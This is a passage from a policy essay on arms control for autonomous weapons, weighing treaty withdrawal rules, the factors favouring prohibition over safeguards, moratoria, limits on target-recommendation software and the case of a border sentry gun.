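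Withdrawal rules matter more for a treaty on autonomous weapons than for the landmine treaty. A state that leaves the landmine treaty needs months to make or buy mines and lay them, but a state that already has armed drones could load forbidden software on the day its withdrawal took effect. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore need a long notice period, and preferably a ban on developing the software as well as on using it.

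### The facts that tip the choice

Whether to prohibit a weapon or rely on safeguards depends on facts that an army can establish before it uses the weapon.

| Fact | Favours safeguards | Favours prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an attack | A missile, radar or warship | A person, or an object that civilians also use |
| Causes of failure | Testers know them and commanders can avoid them | Testers cannot identify them, or they can change after activation |
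| A wrong selection | Someone with independent information can stop it | Nobody can stop it, and civilians may be within reach |
| Wrongful attacks before discovery | A few at most | Dozens or hundreds |
| Evidence | Outsiders can examine the records | Outsiders have only the army's word |
| Human approval of each target | Would come too late | Would cost little |

Either of two facts should be enough to justify prohibiting an autonomous weapon. The first is that it selects people as targets, because its sensors cannot reliably show whether they are lawful targets, and the argument from dignity also applies. The second is that it can change its target profile after activation without firm limits, because earlier tests are then poor evidence of what it will do. In both cases, more supervision would help only if a person reviewed each target, and the weapon would then no longer be autonomous.

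The other facts matter in combination. A weapon that nobody can recall may be acceptable against tanks in an evacuated area but not in inhabited countryside. The appropriate rule in that case is to ban its use in inhabited areas rather than ban the weapon altogether.

The number of wrongful attacks before an army discovers a flaw is roughly the number of selections a day, multiplied by the share that are wrong and by the days it takes to notice. If a hidden flaw makes 5% of selections wrong and the army discovers it after 30 days, a system that makes 200 selections a day will have caused 300 wrongful attacks, while one that makes two a day will have caused three. An army that cannot shorten the delay can reduce the number of selections. If it will do neither, that is a good reason to forbid the use.

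A moratorium makes sense when better evidence could change the decision. If testers have not tried a tank-hunting drone among civilian traffic, a government could forbid its use there until they have done so and published the error rate. The government should state what evidence would end the moratorium, or supporters and opponents will each claim that the evidence favours them. A permanent ban is more appropriate when the objection does not depend on the error rate, or when no realistic test could measure that rate.

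When the facts are missing, the burden of proof should usually fall on the army. Missile defences are a partial exception, because delay endangers the people they protect and some have been in use for decades.

Decision-support systems need a different kind of prohibition. Software that recommends people as targets can be useful to an investigator but disastrous when an officer has only 20 seconds to review a recommendation. A ban on the software would be hard to define and would stop both uses. A government could instead forbid any attack on a person when the only evidence is a model's output or the data the model used. Investigators reviewing an attack could check compliance by looking for other evidence in the target's file.

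A border sentry gun is suited to safeguards in several respects, because it stays in one place, has a cable that an enemy can't jam from a distance, and may face a strip of land where civilians are not allowed. But its targets are people, and someone who crosses the strip may be a deserter, a refugee or a soldier who wants to surrender. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second takes about 11 minutes to cross a kilometre of open ground. That usually leaves time for an operator to look, call out a warning and decide whether to fire, so the army would lose very little from a ban on letting the gun fire by itself.
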